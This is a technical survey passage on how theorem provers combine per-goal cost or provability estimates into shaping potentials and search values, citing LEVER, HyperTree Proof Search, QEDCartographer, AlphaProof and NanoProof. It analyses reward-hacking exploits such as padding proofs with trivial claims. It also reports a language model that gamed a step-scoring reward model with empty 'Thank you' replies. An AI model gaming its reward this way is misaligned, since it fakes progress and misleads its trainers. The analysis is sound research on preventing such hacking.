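A recent system for Lean adds up the expected costs of open goals in dollars. Jain, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *LEVER*, use these sums to guide a search and not as a shaping reward, and their system does not train the prover at all. A language model proposes ways to decompose a goal into lemmas, and Lean checks that the lemmas together imply the goal. The system stores the results in an AND/OR graph. A goal needs only one of its decompositions to succeed (OR), but a decomposition needs all of its subgoals (AND). The values follow the same pattern:

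V(decomposition) = Σ V(subgoal)

V(goal) = min over its decompositions of [ cost of the decomposition + V(decomposition) ]

If each tactic counts as 1, V(goal) is d(g). If the original goal in the running example also had a direct proof of 15 tactics, its value would be the smaller of 1 + (1 + 2 + 7) and 15, which is 11.

For a goal that is still open, the language model guesses the cost by choosing one of seven price ranges, from under $0.016 to over $0.512. On held-out goals it chose the right range 34% of the time and was at most one range off 75% of the time. The search corrects a guess V_0 as it learns the costs v_1, …, v_k of the decompositions it has tried:

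log V = (n log V_0 + log v_1 + … + log v_k) / (n + k)

The constant n sets how many real attempts the guess counts as. With n = 1, a guess of $0.20 and one decomposition that costs $0.80 give a new estimate of $0.40. A failed attempt has no final cost to average in, so the system instead multiplies the estimate by a fixed factor of about 1.85.

At each step the system works on the open goals of the plan with the lowest total. On one problem from the 1972 Putnam competition, it estimated the theorem at $0.72, but the three subgoals of the first decomposition added up to $1.54. It rejected this plan before working on any of them. The second decomposition had two subgoals totaling $0.91, and the system proved both. Jain and colleagues note that such cases are rare and that a new attempt doesn't always save money.

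They also proved in Lean that the recursion is exact when the graph has no cycles and costs are nonnegative and add up along the graph. V(goal) is then the cost of the cheapest complete proof in the graph, and it is infinite exactly when the graph contains no proof. The theorem assumes exact estimates for open goals and counts a shared subgoal once for each use. It supports adding costs to combine them, but it does not cover errors in the estimates.

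For the main experiment, Jain and colleagues ranked the PutnamBench problems by how much an existing agent from NearAI had spent on each, and took ranks 51 to 150. They used 20 of these to calibrate the estimates and the other 80 for the test. Both systems used the same language model with a budget of $3 per problem, and a failure was counted as costing $3.

| | NearAI's agent | LEVER |
|---|---|---|
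| Problems solved | 80.0% | 96.3% |
| Average cost | $1.44 | $0.95 |
| Input tokens per problem | 42.0 million | 17.9 million |

It is unclear how much the sums contributed to the savings. NearAI's agent rereads one long conversation at every turn, whereas LEVER gives each subgoal its own short conversation, and Jain and colleagues attribute the savings to this difference. They did not test the same system with a different rule for combining costs.

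Another of their experiments does show what happens when estimates for open goals are too low. They set the search to minimize the number of theorems that a proof cites from outside its subject, and first estimated 0 citations for every open goal. Starting afresh then always looked better than continuing with a decomposition whose real citation count was already known, and the graphs became huge. An estimate of 4 citations per goal fixed this.

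### Why adding provabilities rewards splits

Suppose the potential is the sum of the provability estimates, Φ(s) = Σ p(g). In the running example, it rises from 0.4 to 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.2 at the split. With γ = 1, the shaping reward for the split is +1.8. The reward is then −0.9 for closing A, −0.8 for closing B and −0.5 for closing C, so the penalty is larger for easier goals.

The sum is the expected number of open goals that the prover can prove. It would be the right value if the prover received a reward of 1 for each of them. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) proves that the value of a list of goals is the sum of their individual values in a similar case, where each goal contributes its own reward until the learner reaches it. Penalties per tactic also add up this way, because each tactic belongs to one goal. The reward for a finished theorem doesn't, because the prover receives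 it once, and only if it closes every goal. No state can therefore be worth more than 1, so a potential of 2.2 is far too high.

Σp is still a function of the state, so the shaping theorem applies. The rewards in the example add up to 1.8 − 0.9 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.4. Any other attempt at the same theorem that ends with potential 0 would have the same total.

The harm comes early in training. Müller and Kudenko show that when Q-learning starts with all action values at 0 and receives no other reward, the sign of the first shaping reward decides whether an action becomes more or less attractive. Here splitting becomes more attractive and closing goals less so. The learner corrects this only once its value estimates for a split include the losses from closing its goals, which may come dozens of tactics later. The step that finishes a proof can also earn a negative total reward. If only A and B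 are open and one combined tactic closes both, the prover receives 1 for the theorem but loses 1.7 in shaping reward, for a total of −0.7.

Removing the penalties for closing goals but keeping the rewards for increases would reward the prover for every trivial claim it adds, as closure credit does.

Using Σp itself as the reward after each tactic is even worse. Suppose an attempt can last 50 tactics, a finished proof earns 1, and estimates stay the same until a goal closes. The 11-tactic proof in the running example then receives a total reward of 9.3. A prover that uses all 50 tactics to state trivial claims, each adding a goal with p = 1, receives 1,295.

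### Two repairs

Both problems disappear if a goal that is certain to succeed contributes 0 and every other goal contributes a negative number. Two simple potentials do this:

Φ(s) = −Σ (1 − p(g))

Φ(s) = Σ log p(g)

With natural logarithms and γ = 1, they produce these rewards in the running example:

| Step | Σ p | −Σ (1 − p) | Σ log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split into A, B and C | +1.8 | −0.2 | −0.105 |
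| Close A | −0.9 | +0.1 | +0.105 |
| Close B | −0.8 | +0.2 | +0.223 |
| Close C | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.693 |
| Total | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.916 |

Closing a goal now earns a reward, and harder goals earn more. The split incurs a small penalty, because the three estimates together imply a slightly lower chance of success than the 0.4 for the original goal. Neither stating nor proving a claim with p = 1 earns any reward.

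The potential −Σ(1 − p) is minus the expected number of open goals that the prover will fail to prove. It is a count potential that weights each goal by its difficulty. The chance that at least one goal fails is at most the sum of the goals' chances of failure, so the chance of proving them all is at least 1 − Σ(1 − p), which is 1 plus the potential. This holds even if the goals depend on each other, provided each estimate is right. After the split, the bound is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, while the actual chance is 0.36 if the goals are independent. The bound is useless when there are many doubtful goals, because it can fall below zero. For six goals with p = 0.5, it is −2.

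If the goals are independent, the chance of proving them all is the product of the estimates, and the potential Σ log p is the logarithm of that chance. This potential is also proportional to the sum of steps if the prover gets each tactic right with probability q and has only one try. A goal that needs d tactics then has p = q^d, so log p = d · log q. With q = 0.9, goals A, B and C would have probabilities of 0.90, 0.81 and 0.48, close to the estimates in the example.

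The logarithm makes the potential very sensitive to small probabilities. If a network lowers its estimate for one goal from 0.01 to 0.001, Σ log p drops by 2.3, more than three times the gain from closing C. The same change lowers −Σ(1 − p) by only 0.009. The prover's chance of finishing the theorem also falls by at most 0.009, so when the only reward is 1 for a finished proof, the logarithm greatly exaggerates the loss. It also makes the potential infinite when an estimate is exactly 0, so the designer needs to set a lower limit for p.

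## Multiplying per-goal estimates

If the open goals are independent, the potential Σ log p is the logarithm of the chance of proving them all. A designer can also use that chance itself:

Φ(s) = Π p(g)

where the product runs over all open goals. In the running example, with γ = 1, it develops like this:

| Step | Product afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| (original goal) | 0.40 | |
| Split into A, B and C | 0.36 | −0.04 |
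| Close A | 0.40 | +0.04 |
| Close B | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Close C | 1 | +0.50 |

The split lowers the potential by 0.04, whereas summing the estimates would raise it by 1.8. The 1 in the last row is the value of a product with no factors. But the empty list is an end state, so its potential must be 0 instead. Closing C then changes the potential by −0.50, and adding the reward of 1 for finishing the theorem still gives the prover +0.50 for that step.

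If the estimates are the current prover's true success rates, the −0.04 also means that this split is slightly worse than the prover's average first tactic. The prover succeeds on the original goal 40% of the time, averaged over all the tactics it might try first, and 36% of the time after this split.

### Two cases in which the product is exact

The first case is the chance of success. Suppose the only reward is 1 for a finished proof, γ = 1, and success on one goal does not change the chance of success on another. Then the current prover's expected return from a list of goals is exactly the product of its success rates on the single goals. (A shared term breaks this assumption, and so does a shared time limit.)

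The product is also exact for a prover that never fails but takes time. Let d(g) again be the number of tactics in the shortest proof of g, and give each goal the value γ^d(g). If the prover works on the goals one after another, the numbers of tactics add up, and so

Π γ^d(g) = γ^(Σ d(g))

With γ = 0.9, goals A, B and C have values 0.90, 0.81 and 0.48, and their product is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The original goal needs 11 tactics, so its value is 0.9^11, or about 0.31. The shaping reward for the split is 0.9 · 0.9^10 − 0.9^11 = 0, as it should be for an optimal tactic. If the split is followed by a rewrite that makes no progress, that rewrite has a shaping reward of 0.9 · 0.35 − 0.35 = −0.035.

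The exponent in each goal's estimate has to count every tactic. With a reward of 1 for success, V* for a single goal is γ^(d−1), which leaves out one tactic. Multiplying these values for A, B and C gives 0.9^7, but the correct V* for the three together is 0.9^9. If each goal's estimate is γ^d instead, the product is γ times the V* for all the goals together, however many are open.

Both cases follow from one identity. Let T(g) be the number of tactics that the current prover needs for g, and let v(g) be the average of γ^T(g) over many attempts, counting each failure as 0. If the outcomes for different goals are independent, the average of γ^(T(A) + T(B) + T(C)) equals v(A) · v(B) · v(C). With γ = 1, v is the success rate. If the prover always needs exactly d tactics, v is γ^d. A value of 0.48 can therefore mean a 48% chance of success if γ = 1, or a certain proof in seven tactics if γ = 0.9.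 The product is correct for both cases and any mixture of them, provided that all the estimates use the same γ.

### Credit depends on the other goals

When the prover closes a goal with estimate p, the product rises by

(1 − p) · (product of the estimates for the other open goals)

The reward for closing a goal therefore depends on when the prover closes it. Closing A first gives 0.04, but closing it last gives 0.10. The order A, B, C gives rewards of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.50, while the order C, B, A gives 0.36, 0.18 and 0.10. The total is 0.64 in both cases.

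This scaling is correct for a prover that receives nothing for an unfinished theorem. Suppose the split had also produced a fourth goal, D, with an estimate of 0.01. The product after the split would be 0.0036, and closing A, B and C would raise it to only 0.01, a total gain of 0.0064. If D's estimate were 0, closing them would produce no gain. That is correct if D has no proof, because closing the other goals then can't finish the theorem.

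But the network may give D a low estimate even though D is provable. Almost all the credit then comes from closing D rather than the three earlier goals, so the shaping reward gives hardly any more guidance than the plain reward at the end of the proof.

Moderate errors in the per-goal estimates matter when there are many goals. Suppose a goal with a 0.60 chance of being proved is split into ten goals, each with a true chance of 0.95. The chance of proving all ten is also 0.60, so the split leaves the prover as well off as before. But if each of the ten is estimated at 0.9, the product is 0.35, and the split earns −0.25. A constant error per goal also accumulates under a sum of remaining steps, but there the errors add instead of multiplying.

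### The product in HyperTree Proof Search

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) used the product of per-goal estimates to guide a tree search. One network proposes tactics, and a critic estimates the chance of proving a goal. The system, from Meta, worked in Lean, Metamath (a formal system whose only rule is substitution) and Equations, an environment the team built for proving mathematical identities.

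In each round, the search selects a whole partial proof, with one tactic for every goal that it has already expanded. It then tries new tactics on the leaves, the goals at the ends of the branches. A leaf gets the value 1 if it is solved and 0 if Lean rejects every tactic the network proposes for it. The critic estimates the value of any other leaf. The search then works back towards the theorem, and each goal receives the product of the values of the subgoals that its tactic created. If a tactic produces two subgoals, one already solved and the other with an estimate of 0.1, the parent's value is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. The search averages these products over all the rounds in which it chose the tactic.

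Lample and colleagues state their assumption openly: they treat the solvability of subgoals as independent "for simplicity".

The critic is a language model that chooses between two outputs, provable and unprovable, and its estimate is the probability it assigns to "provable". After each search it trains on three kinds of goals:

- Solved goals have the target 1.
- Goals for which every proposed tactic failed or led to a dead end have the target 0.
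- Goals that the search visited often but did not settle have as their target the average value that the search computed for the best tactic.

The last of these targets made a large difference in one environment. Lample and colleagues also trained a critic with the target 0 for every unsolved goal, and ran the system with no critic at all, using 0.5 for the leaves:

| Critic | Metamath, validation | Metamath, test | Equations |
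|---|---|---|---|
| Search values for unsettled goals | 68.6% | 57.4% | 78.1% |
| 0 for all unsolved goals | 67.6% | 57.4% | 63.1% |
| No critic | 64.8% | 52.2% | 65.6% |

The Metamath columns show the share of theorems proved within eight attempts, and the Equations column shows the share of 160 identities proved at least once during training. In Equations, the critic that treated goals not yet proved as unprovable did worse than no critic. Multiplication may have made its underestimates more harmful. If a critic gives three provable goals 0.1 each instead of 0.5, their product falls from 0.125 to 0.001.

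In the last row, every leaf gets 0.5, so a partial proof with n leaves has the value 0.5^n, which depends only on n. The experiment therefore comes close to comparing a goal count with a product of learned estimates, and the learned estimates did better in all three columns. The comparison is imperfect because removing the critic also removed the critic's share of the training.

The system proved 41.0% of the MiniF2F test problems with 64 attempts each, a result now mainly of historical interest. Kripner and Straka built NanoProof along similar lines, and it proves 50.8% with 16 attempts and about one-ninetieth of the computing power. However, NanoProof trains on proof depth and does not multiply the goals' chances of success.

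### The product in TacticToe

*Learned Provability Likelihood for Tactical Search* (Gauthier, 2021) added a product of per-goal estimates to TacticToe, an existing prover for HOL4. A small neural network estimates the provability of each goal that a tactic creates, and the tactic's value is the product of these estimates. When the search makes progress on one of the goals, it multiplies that goal's new value by the average values of the others, counting proved goals as 1.

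Gauthier's main example shows how much one doubtful goal can lower the product. The theorem is that twice the sum of the numbers from 0 to n equals n(n + 1), and the search tried induction among other tactics. In round 22, a rewrite turned the base case into a goal with an estimate of 0.95. The step case had an average value of only 0.00003, so the value passed back to the induction was 0.95 × 0.00003, or about 0.00003. The search found a proof after 427 rounds.

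With 30 seconds per theorem, TacticToe proved 8,913 of 15,948 library theorems using the trained estimates, and 8,812 when every new goal had the value 1. Using the trained estimates gained 239 theorems and lost 138. Gauthier took the training examples from successful searches and labelled every goal without a proof as negative, much like the critic that did badly in Equations. This may be one reason the gain was small.

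Gauthier describes the product as a lower bound on provability because it assumes independence. It is a lower bound when proving one goal makes the others more likely to succeed, but it can be too high when success on one goal makes another less likely.

### QEDCartographer's value equation

Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *QEDCartographer*, built a prover for Rocq around the discounted product. They treat a proof state as a set of obligations, their word for goals, and train a network to estimate the value of each obligation separately. In the Bellman equation, the value of a state s depends on the next reward and on V(s'), the value of the single next state. In QEDCartographer, s is one obligation, and a tactic can turn it into several. So the system replaces V(s') with the product over all obligations that the tactic produces:

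V(s) = max over tactics a of [ γ · Π V(s') ]

A tactic that closes the obligation leaves no goals, so the product is empty and equals 1, and the tactic's value is γ. This 1 replaces the reward for finishing, so the formula no longer has a reward term. An obligation that needs n tactics has the value γⁿ.

One example is the theorem that n + 0 = n for every natural number n. Induction produces a base case that needs one more tactic and a step case that needs five. With γ = 0.9, the two goals have values 0.9 and 0.9^5 = 0.59. The value of the state after the induction is their product, 0.9^6 = 0.531, where the exponent is the total number of remaining tactics.

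A logarithm turns values back into steps:

steps(s) = log_γ V(s)

For a whole proof state, the system adds these numbers over the open obligations. In the example, log_0.9 0.9 + log_0.9 0.59 = 1 + 5 = 6. The A* search always continues the partial proof with the lowest total of tactics used so far and estimated tactics remaining. For n + 0 = n, it first tries `intros`, which introduces the variable n and has an estimated total of 4.0, against 6.0 for induction. But the three tactics it considers next have totals of 7.2, 6.1 and 7.6, so it goes back to induction and finds the proof.

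Training starts from human proofs. An obligation that a person proved in four tactics has the target γ^4, and the target rises if the prover finds a shorter proof. If every tactic the system considers for an obligation produces an error, the target is 0. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues excluded human proofs of one or two tactics, which didn't help, and those of six or more, which took too long. That left 15,005 obligations.

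The system was tested on CoqGym, a benchmark of 68,501 theorems from 124 open-source projects, with 26 projects held out for testing. It was compared with Proverbot9001, which has the same kind of tactic predictor but searches depth-first without value estimates. Both provers had 512 search steps per theorem.

| | Proverbot9001 | QEDCartographer |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems proved | 2,259 (19.8%) | 2,445 (21.4%) |
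| Average proof length in tactics | 7.87 | 5.86 |
| Average search steps per proof | 45.9 | 33.7 |

The last two rows cover only theorems that both provers solved. On these, QEDCartographer's proofs were 26% shorter and took 27% fewer search steps. Proverbot9001 proved 2,400 theorems without the 512-step limit, so the limit caused much of its deficit.

### What the experiments isolate

The comparison with Proverbot9001 involves both a different search algorithm and the addition of learned values, but further experiments separate some of these effects. On CoqGym, A* proved 148 more theorems than best-first search, which ignores the tactics already used. On the proofs of CompCert, a verified C compiler, best-first search proved 22% more theorems with the learned values than with the tactic predictor's probabilities. Training on single obligations as well as whole theorems raised the number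 of CompCert theorems proved from 99 to 103. Varying γ between 0.5 and 0.99 had no significant effect.

None of these experiments replaces the product with another rule. Neither do those of Lample and colleagues or Gauthier, apart from the near-count in the run without a critic. The prover in *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) takes the minimum of the per-goal estimates, and the paper tests those estimates only by switching them off.

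If V = γ^steps, a best-first search visits states in the same order whether it ranks them by the product of the values or by the sum of remaining steps, because the state with the highest product always has the lowest sum. The choice matters when a method uses the size of the values as well as their order, as in a shaping reward or a search that averages values over many rounds. For a designer of shaping rewards, QEDCartographer's results therefore support learning a value for each goal, but give little evidence on whether to multiply the values or add their logarithms.

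The product and the minimum can rank states differently. The chance of proving two goals is the chance of proving the harder one times the chance of proving the easier one given that the harder one was proved. If the goals are independent, the second factor is the easier goal's own estimate, and the result is the product. If a prover that can prove the harder goal can always prove the easier one, the second factor is 1 and the result is the minimum. *Predicting The Performance of Minimax and Product in Game-Tree* (2013) derives the corresponding result for games, where a player needs only one of two moves to be winning. If the weaker-looking move almost never wins when the stronger-looking one loses, the stronger move's value is enough to estimate the position's value, which favours minimax over the product.

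### Hand-made rewards and unnecessary goals

Sanchez-Stern and colleagues chose a value equation without explicit rewards because they distrust hand-made ones. In their examples, an agent rewarded for making goals simpler may learn to run only `exfalso`. This tactic replaces the goal with "False", which is as simple as a goal can be but has a proof only if the hypotheses contradict each other. An agent penalized for errors may learn to repeat `simpl`, a simplification tactic that never fails, without making progress on the proof.

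Both examples concern rewards that are not potential differences. A preference for simple goals becomes harmless if it is expressed as a potential Φ equal to minus the number of symbols in the goal. If `exfalso` turns a goal with 20 symbols into "False", counted as one symbol, the agent receives +19, then +1 when the attempt ends and the potential returns to 0. The total is 20. With γ = 1, every other attempt at the same theorem also receives a total of 20 from the potential, including a successful one. The agent may still try `exfalso` too often early in training, before it has learned what follows. The penalty for errors cannot be expressed as a potential, because a failed tactic leaves the state unchanged and a potential cannot distinguish it from a harmless tactic that also changes nothing.

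A product of good provability estimates gives a better signal in both cases. Unless the hypotheses are contradictory, `exfalso` lowers the potential from, say, 0.4 to almost 0, which gives a reward of about −0.4. Repeating `simpl` with no effect gives a reward of γΦ − Φ, which is −0.004 for Φ = 0.4 and γ = 0.99. A negative potential, such as minus the goal count, would give a small positive reward for the same idle step.

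Sanchez-Stern and colleagues also write that values between 0 and 1 stop an agent from gaining by creating and proving unnecessary goals. This is correct for their value equation. Suppose that in a state with value V, the agent states a side claim that doesn't help with the proof. If the claim's estimate is v, the value of this tactic is γ · v · V. Since v is at most 1, this is less than V, so the agent gains nothing by stating the claim. With γ = 0.9, a claim that takes one tactic to prove has v = 0.9, and stating it leaves 0.81 · V. This is the correct discount for two wasted tactics, one to state the claim and one to prove it.

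Without the bound, the values in the equation would grow without limit. If the network gives trivial claims an estimate of 1.2, stating one has the value 0.9 × 1.2 · V = 1.08 · V, which is more than V. Stating ten of them multiplies the value by 2.16. The maximum in the equation would therefore select this useless tactic again and again.

A reward defined as a potential difference does not need the bound. With the same faulty estimate of 1.2, a potential of 0.4 and γ = 1, stating the claim raises the potential to 0.48 and gives a reward of 0.08. Closing it returns the potential to 0.4 and gives a reward of −0.08. The two rewards cancel because potential differences telescope for any Φ.

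If a designer rewards increases in the product and ignores decreases, the prover can still gain reward by adding unnecessary goals, as it can with closure credit, even though every estimate is between 0 and 1. Suppose only C is open, with p = 0.5, and the prover states a side claim with an estimate of 0.9. The product falls to 0.45 without a penalty, then rises to 0.5 when the prover closes the claim, for a reward of 0.05. Ten such claims earn a total of 0.5, the same reward as proving C.

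### The logarithm of the product

With Φ = Σ log p, closing a goal earns −log p, whatever else is open. The table compares this with the product for goal B, which has p = 0.8:

| Other open goals | Credit for B, product | Credit for B, logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.223 |
| C, with p = 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.223 |
| Nine goals with p = 0.9 | 0.077 | 0.223 |
| C and a goal with p = 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.223 |

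With the logarithm, the reward for closing B does not shrink when there are many other goals or when the network wrongly gives one of them an estimate near 0. However, the prover also receives 0.223 for closing B when another goal is false and the attempt cannot succeed. The prover loses this gain when the potential returns to 0 at the end of the attempt, but that may be much later.

Whether the product or its logarithm is closer to V* depends on the task's reward. The product suits a task with a single reward for the finished theorem. Its shaping rewards then have a natural scale, because the potential cannot change by more than 1. The logarithm suits a task with a penalty for each tactic, because for values of the form γ^d it is proportional to the sum of remaining steps. Changes in the logarithm are unbounded near p = 0.

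In the search of Jain and colleagues, a false goal has infinite cost, the counterpart of log 0, which rules out the plan. In a potential, the lower limit on p determines the penalty for such a goal. With a minimum of 0.001, a hopeless goal contributes −6.9 to the potential, so the penalty for a split that produces one is nearly seven times the reward for a finished theorem. Two hopeless goals contribute −13.8, although a state with two is no worse than a state with one. Because the potential is negative, with γ = 0.99 the prover also earns 0.069 for every idle step while one such goal is open. A minimum of 0.05 reduces the contribution to −3.0 and the idle reward to 0.03, but the potential can no longer distinguish a goal with a 5% chance of being proved from one with no chance.

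## Taking the hardest goal as the value of the state

With a sum or a product, every open goal affects the potential. A simpler rule looks only at the hardest goal. If d(g) is again the number of tactics that goal g still needs, the potential is

Φ(s) = min (−d(g)) = −max d(g)

and for provability estimates it is min p(g). AlphaProof and NanoProof both use the first form, though they use it to define the return itself and not as a potential.

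### AlphaProof's return

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, which gives each tactic a reward of −1. When a tactic splits a goal into independent goals, AlphaProof turns each one into a separate proof state. Their combined return is the minimum of their individual returns, which is the return of the longest branch. In the running example, goals A, B and C have returns of −1, −2 and −7, so the list has a return of −7. The original goal has a return of −8, because the split takes one tactic. Summing the returns instead would give −10 for the list and −11 for the original goal.

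Hubert and colleagues call the sum the more natural choice, since it would minimize the total number of tactics in the proof. They chose the minimum because it encourages the prover to split goals into parts of balanced difficulty. The two rules can rank splits in opposite orders:

| Steps needed for the three goals | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 9 | −11 | −9 |
| 5, 5 and 5 | −15 | −5 |

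The sum favours the first split and the minimum favours the second, although the second leads to a proof with four more tactics.

A plausible reason for wanting balance is that it reduces the amount of search. Suppose each additional tactic in a branch doubles the number of partial proofs the search has to try. The first split then takes 2 + 2 + 512 = 516 trials, and the second takes 3 × 32 = 96. If the number of trials grows this fast, the length of the longest branch predicts it better than the total number of tactics does.

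Real proofs of similar size can also differ a lot in depth. In the Equations environment, the shortest proof that Lample and colleagues' system found for sin(2π + x) = sin(x) has 69 steps, and the shortest for cos(x + y)cos(x − y) = cos²(x) − sin²(y) has 64. Under a sum, the two identities are about equally hard. But the longest branch has 16 steps in the first proof and 64 in the second, so under the minimum the second identity is four times as hard.

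### Parallel and sequential steps

Whether the minimum equals V* depends on whether the prover receives its reward per tactic or per round. If it applies one tactic at a time and receives −1 for each, V* is minus the total number of remaining steps. If it instead applies one tactic to every open goal in each round and receives −1 per round, V* is −max d(g). Goals that need 1, 1 and 9 steps then take nine rounds, and goals that need 5, 5 and 5 take five.

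The minimum therefore measures the time a prover needs with a separate worker for every goal. With only two workers, the total work matters again. The first split still takes nine rounds, but the second now takes eight. Working in parallel also doesn't reduce the total work a proof requires. Jain and colleagues add up costs in their search because a decomposition requires proving all of its subgoals.

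If the task counts tactics one after another, the minimum is still a legitimate potential, but not the ideal one. The table uses −8 as the potential of the original goal:

| Step | Potential afterwards | Shaping reward | Cost of the tactics | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split into A, B and C | −7 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Close A | −7 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Close B | −7 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Close C | 0 | +7 | −7 | 0 |

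With Φ = V*, every number in the last column would be 0. Here, closing A and B is penalized by a total of 3, as if it were a mistake, although the proof needs both. After the split, the potential is 3 too high because it ignores the three tactics that A and B need. The max heuristic in planning ignores the easier subgoals in the same way.

Using the minimum as a potential does not reproduce AlphaProof's preference for balanced splits. If the real reward is −1 per tactic, shaping leaves the proof with the fewest tactics optimal, so the split into 1, 1 and 9 steps is still better. The balanced split earns 4 more at first because its potential is −5 rather than −9. But the prover then uses ten tactics on the first two goals without any shaping reward, and the advantage is gone by the end of the proof. To make balanced splits optimal, the designer has to change the return, as Hubert and colleagues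 did.

### Working on the hardest goal first

AlphaProof's tree search uses the same idea to decide which goal to work on. It converts the estimated return V into a number between 0 and 1,

Q = γ^(−V−1)

so a goal that needs n more tactics has Q = γ^(n−1). When the search chooses between tactics for one goal, it favours a high Q. At an AND node, where it has to prove every goal that a split created, it skips the goals it has already proved and replaces Q with 1 − Q, which is largest for the hardest goal. (The paper describes this goal as the one with the largest V, but V is minus the number of steps, so the formula selects the smallest.) When the search passes its results back towards the theorem, the AND node receives the minimum V of its goals.

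The search adds an exploration bonus for goals it has visited less often, so it doesn't work only on the hardest goal. In their supplement, Hubert and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and multiply the bonus at AND nodes by 64. For A, B and C, 1 − Q is then 0, 0.01 and 0.059. If the search has visited each goal once, and all three are still open with unchanged estimates, then under the published settings the next three visits go to C and the fourth to B.

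*Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover from the company Harmonic that follows a similar rule. The prover explores the most promising tactic and then the hardest resulting state, so that it works on the proof's bottleneck first. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Starting with the hardest goal saves work if the prover can't prove it. Suppose the goals are independent, the prover gives up at the first failure, and every attempt takes the same amount of work. With the provability estimates from the running example, the order C, B, A takes 1.9 attempts on average and the order A, B, C takes 2.62. But harder goals usually take longer. If attempts at A, B and C take 1, 2 and 7 tactics whether or not they succeed, the order C, B, A takes 8.4 tactics on average and the order A, B, C takes 7.84, because a failure on A or B avoids the long attempt at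 C.

Lample and colleagues raise a different objection. A search that follows the hardest-looking goal can overlook one that looks easy but has no proof, so it may spend a long time on C while A is false. Their own search avoids this because each round covers all the goals of a partial proof. *Aristotle* describes another defence, in which the search can also try to prove the negation of the goal in every single-goal state and drop that branch if it succeeds.

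AlphaProof can also disprove statements, but its training does not directly teach the value network to recognize unprovable goals. The network learns only from completed proofs and disproofs, because the system discards failed attempts. The network estimates how long a proof is likely to be if one exists, so it can predict a short proof for a false goal.

### NanoProof's depth reward

Kripner and Straka closely follow AlphaProof's search in NanoProof. The prover receives one reward at the end of a successful attempt,

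r = −d

where d is the depth of the proof tree. They want this reward to encourage short proofs with as much branching as possible. The critic predicts the depth of the remaining proof below each state, as a number from 1 to 64. A minimum always stays within this range, whereas a sum over many goals could exceed it.

Kripner and Straka trained NanoProof, a model with one billion parameters, from scratch. It solved 50.8% of MiniF2F with 16 attempts per problem and 512 search iterations per attempt. Supervised training took 16.3 hours on four A100 GPUs, reinforcement learning took 45 hours on four MI250 accelerators, and the final evaluation took 11 hours on four MI250s. Together, these stages used about 3.8 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Kripner and Straka estimate that AlphaProof used about 63,000 times as many, including the computation it spent on individual test problems.

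AlphaProof's results are much stronger. It proved 96.3% of the problems in a corrected version of the MiniF2F test set, with an average of two minutes per problem on one Google TPU. It also solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after two to three days of additional training for each.

Neither result isolates the effect of the minimum. Hubert and colleagues do not report a run that uses the sum. Kripner and Straka tested only one component separately, a method for sampling more varied tactics, and say they lacked the computing power to test others. Comparing the minimum with the sum would need little new data, since their LeanTree dataset already stores the size and depth of every partial proof. One could train a second critic on size and have the search pass back sums instead of minimums.

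### The minimum of provability estimates

With provability estimates and γ = 1, the minimum changes like this in the running example:

| Step | Minimum afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| (original goal) | 0.40 | |
| Split into A, B and C | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Close A | 0.50 | 0 |
| Close B | 0.50 | 0 |
| Close C | 1 | +0.50 |

As with the product, the 1 in the last row stands for the reward for finishing the theorem.

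The split earns +0.10 because C looks easier than the original goal. But if the goals are independent, the chance of proving all three is 0.36, so the split makes success slightly less likely. The error grows with the number of goals. In the earlier split of a goal with p = 0.60 into ten with p = 0.95, the chance of success stays at 0.60, but the minimum rises to 0.95 and the split earns +0.35. The prover loses this reward only at the end of the attempt, when the potential drops to 0, so a learner may need many failed attempts to discover that such a split is no improvement.

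Unnecessary goals earn no reward as long as they look easier than the hardest open goal. If C is open with p = 0.5, stating and proving 1 + 1 = 2 leaves the minimum at 0.5 throughout. This holds even if the designer forgets to penalize decreases, a mistake that rewards adding such goals under the product. To exploit the mistake with the minimum, the prover needs an easy claim that looks harder than C. A claim with an estimate of 0.3 would lower the minimum to 0.3 without a penalty, and proving it would then earn 0.2.

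A related experiment with mathematics in ordinary language also found that a minimum makes padding less attractive. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained language models with a second model that scored each step of a solution. They compared two ways of crediting a step: the sum of the scores from that step onwards, and their minimum. The table shows the average over five benchmarks for a model that started at 39.5:

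| Credit for a step | Course of the training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of later scores | Collapsed at step 25 | About 30 at step 80 |
| Minimum of later scores | Stable for more than 200 steps | 49.3 at its best |
| Minimum, plus checked answers for a tenth of the problems | Stable | 53.3 at its best |

The minimum did not prevent reward hacking entirely. Without checked answers, the model began giving empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" at about training step 270, and these received high scores. Cheng and colleagues took the minimum over successive steps of one solution, not over open goals, and the sum they tested does not telescope. The experiment shows that adding up raw scores is dangerous, but it doesn't compare two potentials.

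The minimum depends only on the hardest goal, so padding the state with easy goals doesn't raise it, but most of the progress in a proof doesn't raise it either. Closing A and B earns no positive reward. With γ = 0.99, each tactic that leaves the minimum at 0.5 has a shaping reward of −0.005, whether it closes a goal or makes no progress. If ten goals are open and each has p = 0.5, the prover can close nine of them without changing the potential.

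Rewards come earlier if the prover starts with the hardest goal. Closing the goals in the order C, B, A earns rewards of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, while the order A, B, C earns 0, 0 and 0.5. Both orders total 0.5, but the first gives the learner feedback after each goal.

### Errors in the estimates

Unlike a sum, the minimum gives the correct reward for a split when the network makes the same error for every goal. If the network overestimates each goal by b steps, the potential is −max d(g) − b however many goals are open, so b cancels when the potential before the split is subtracted from the potential after it.

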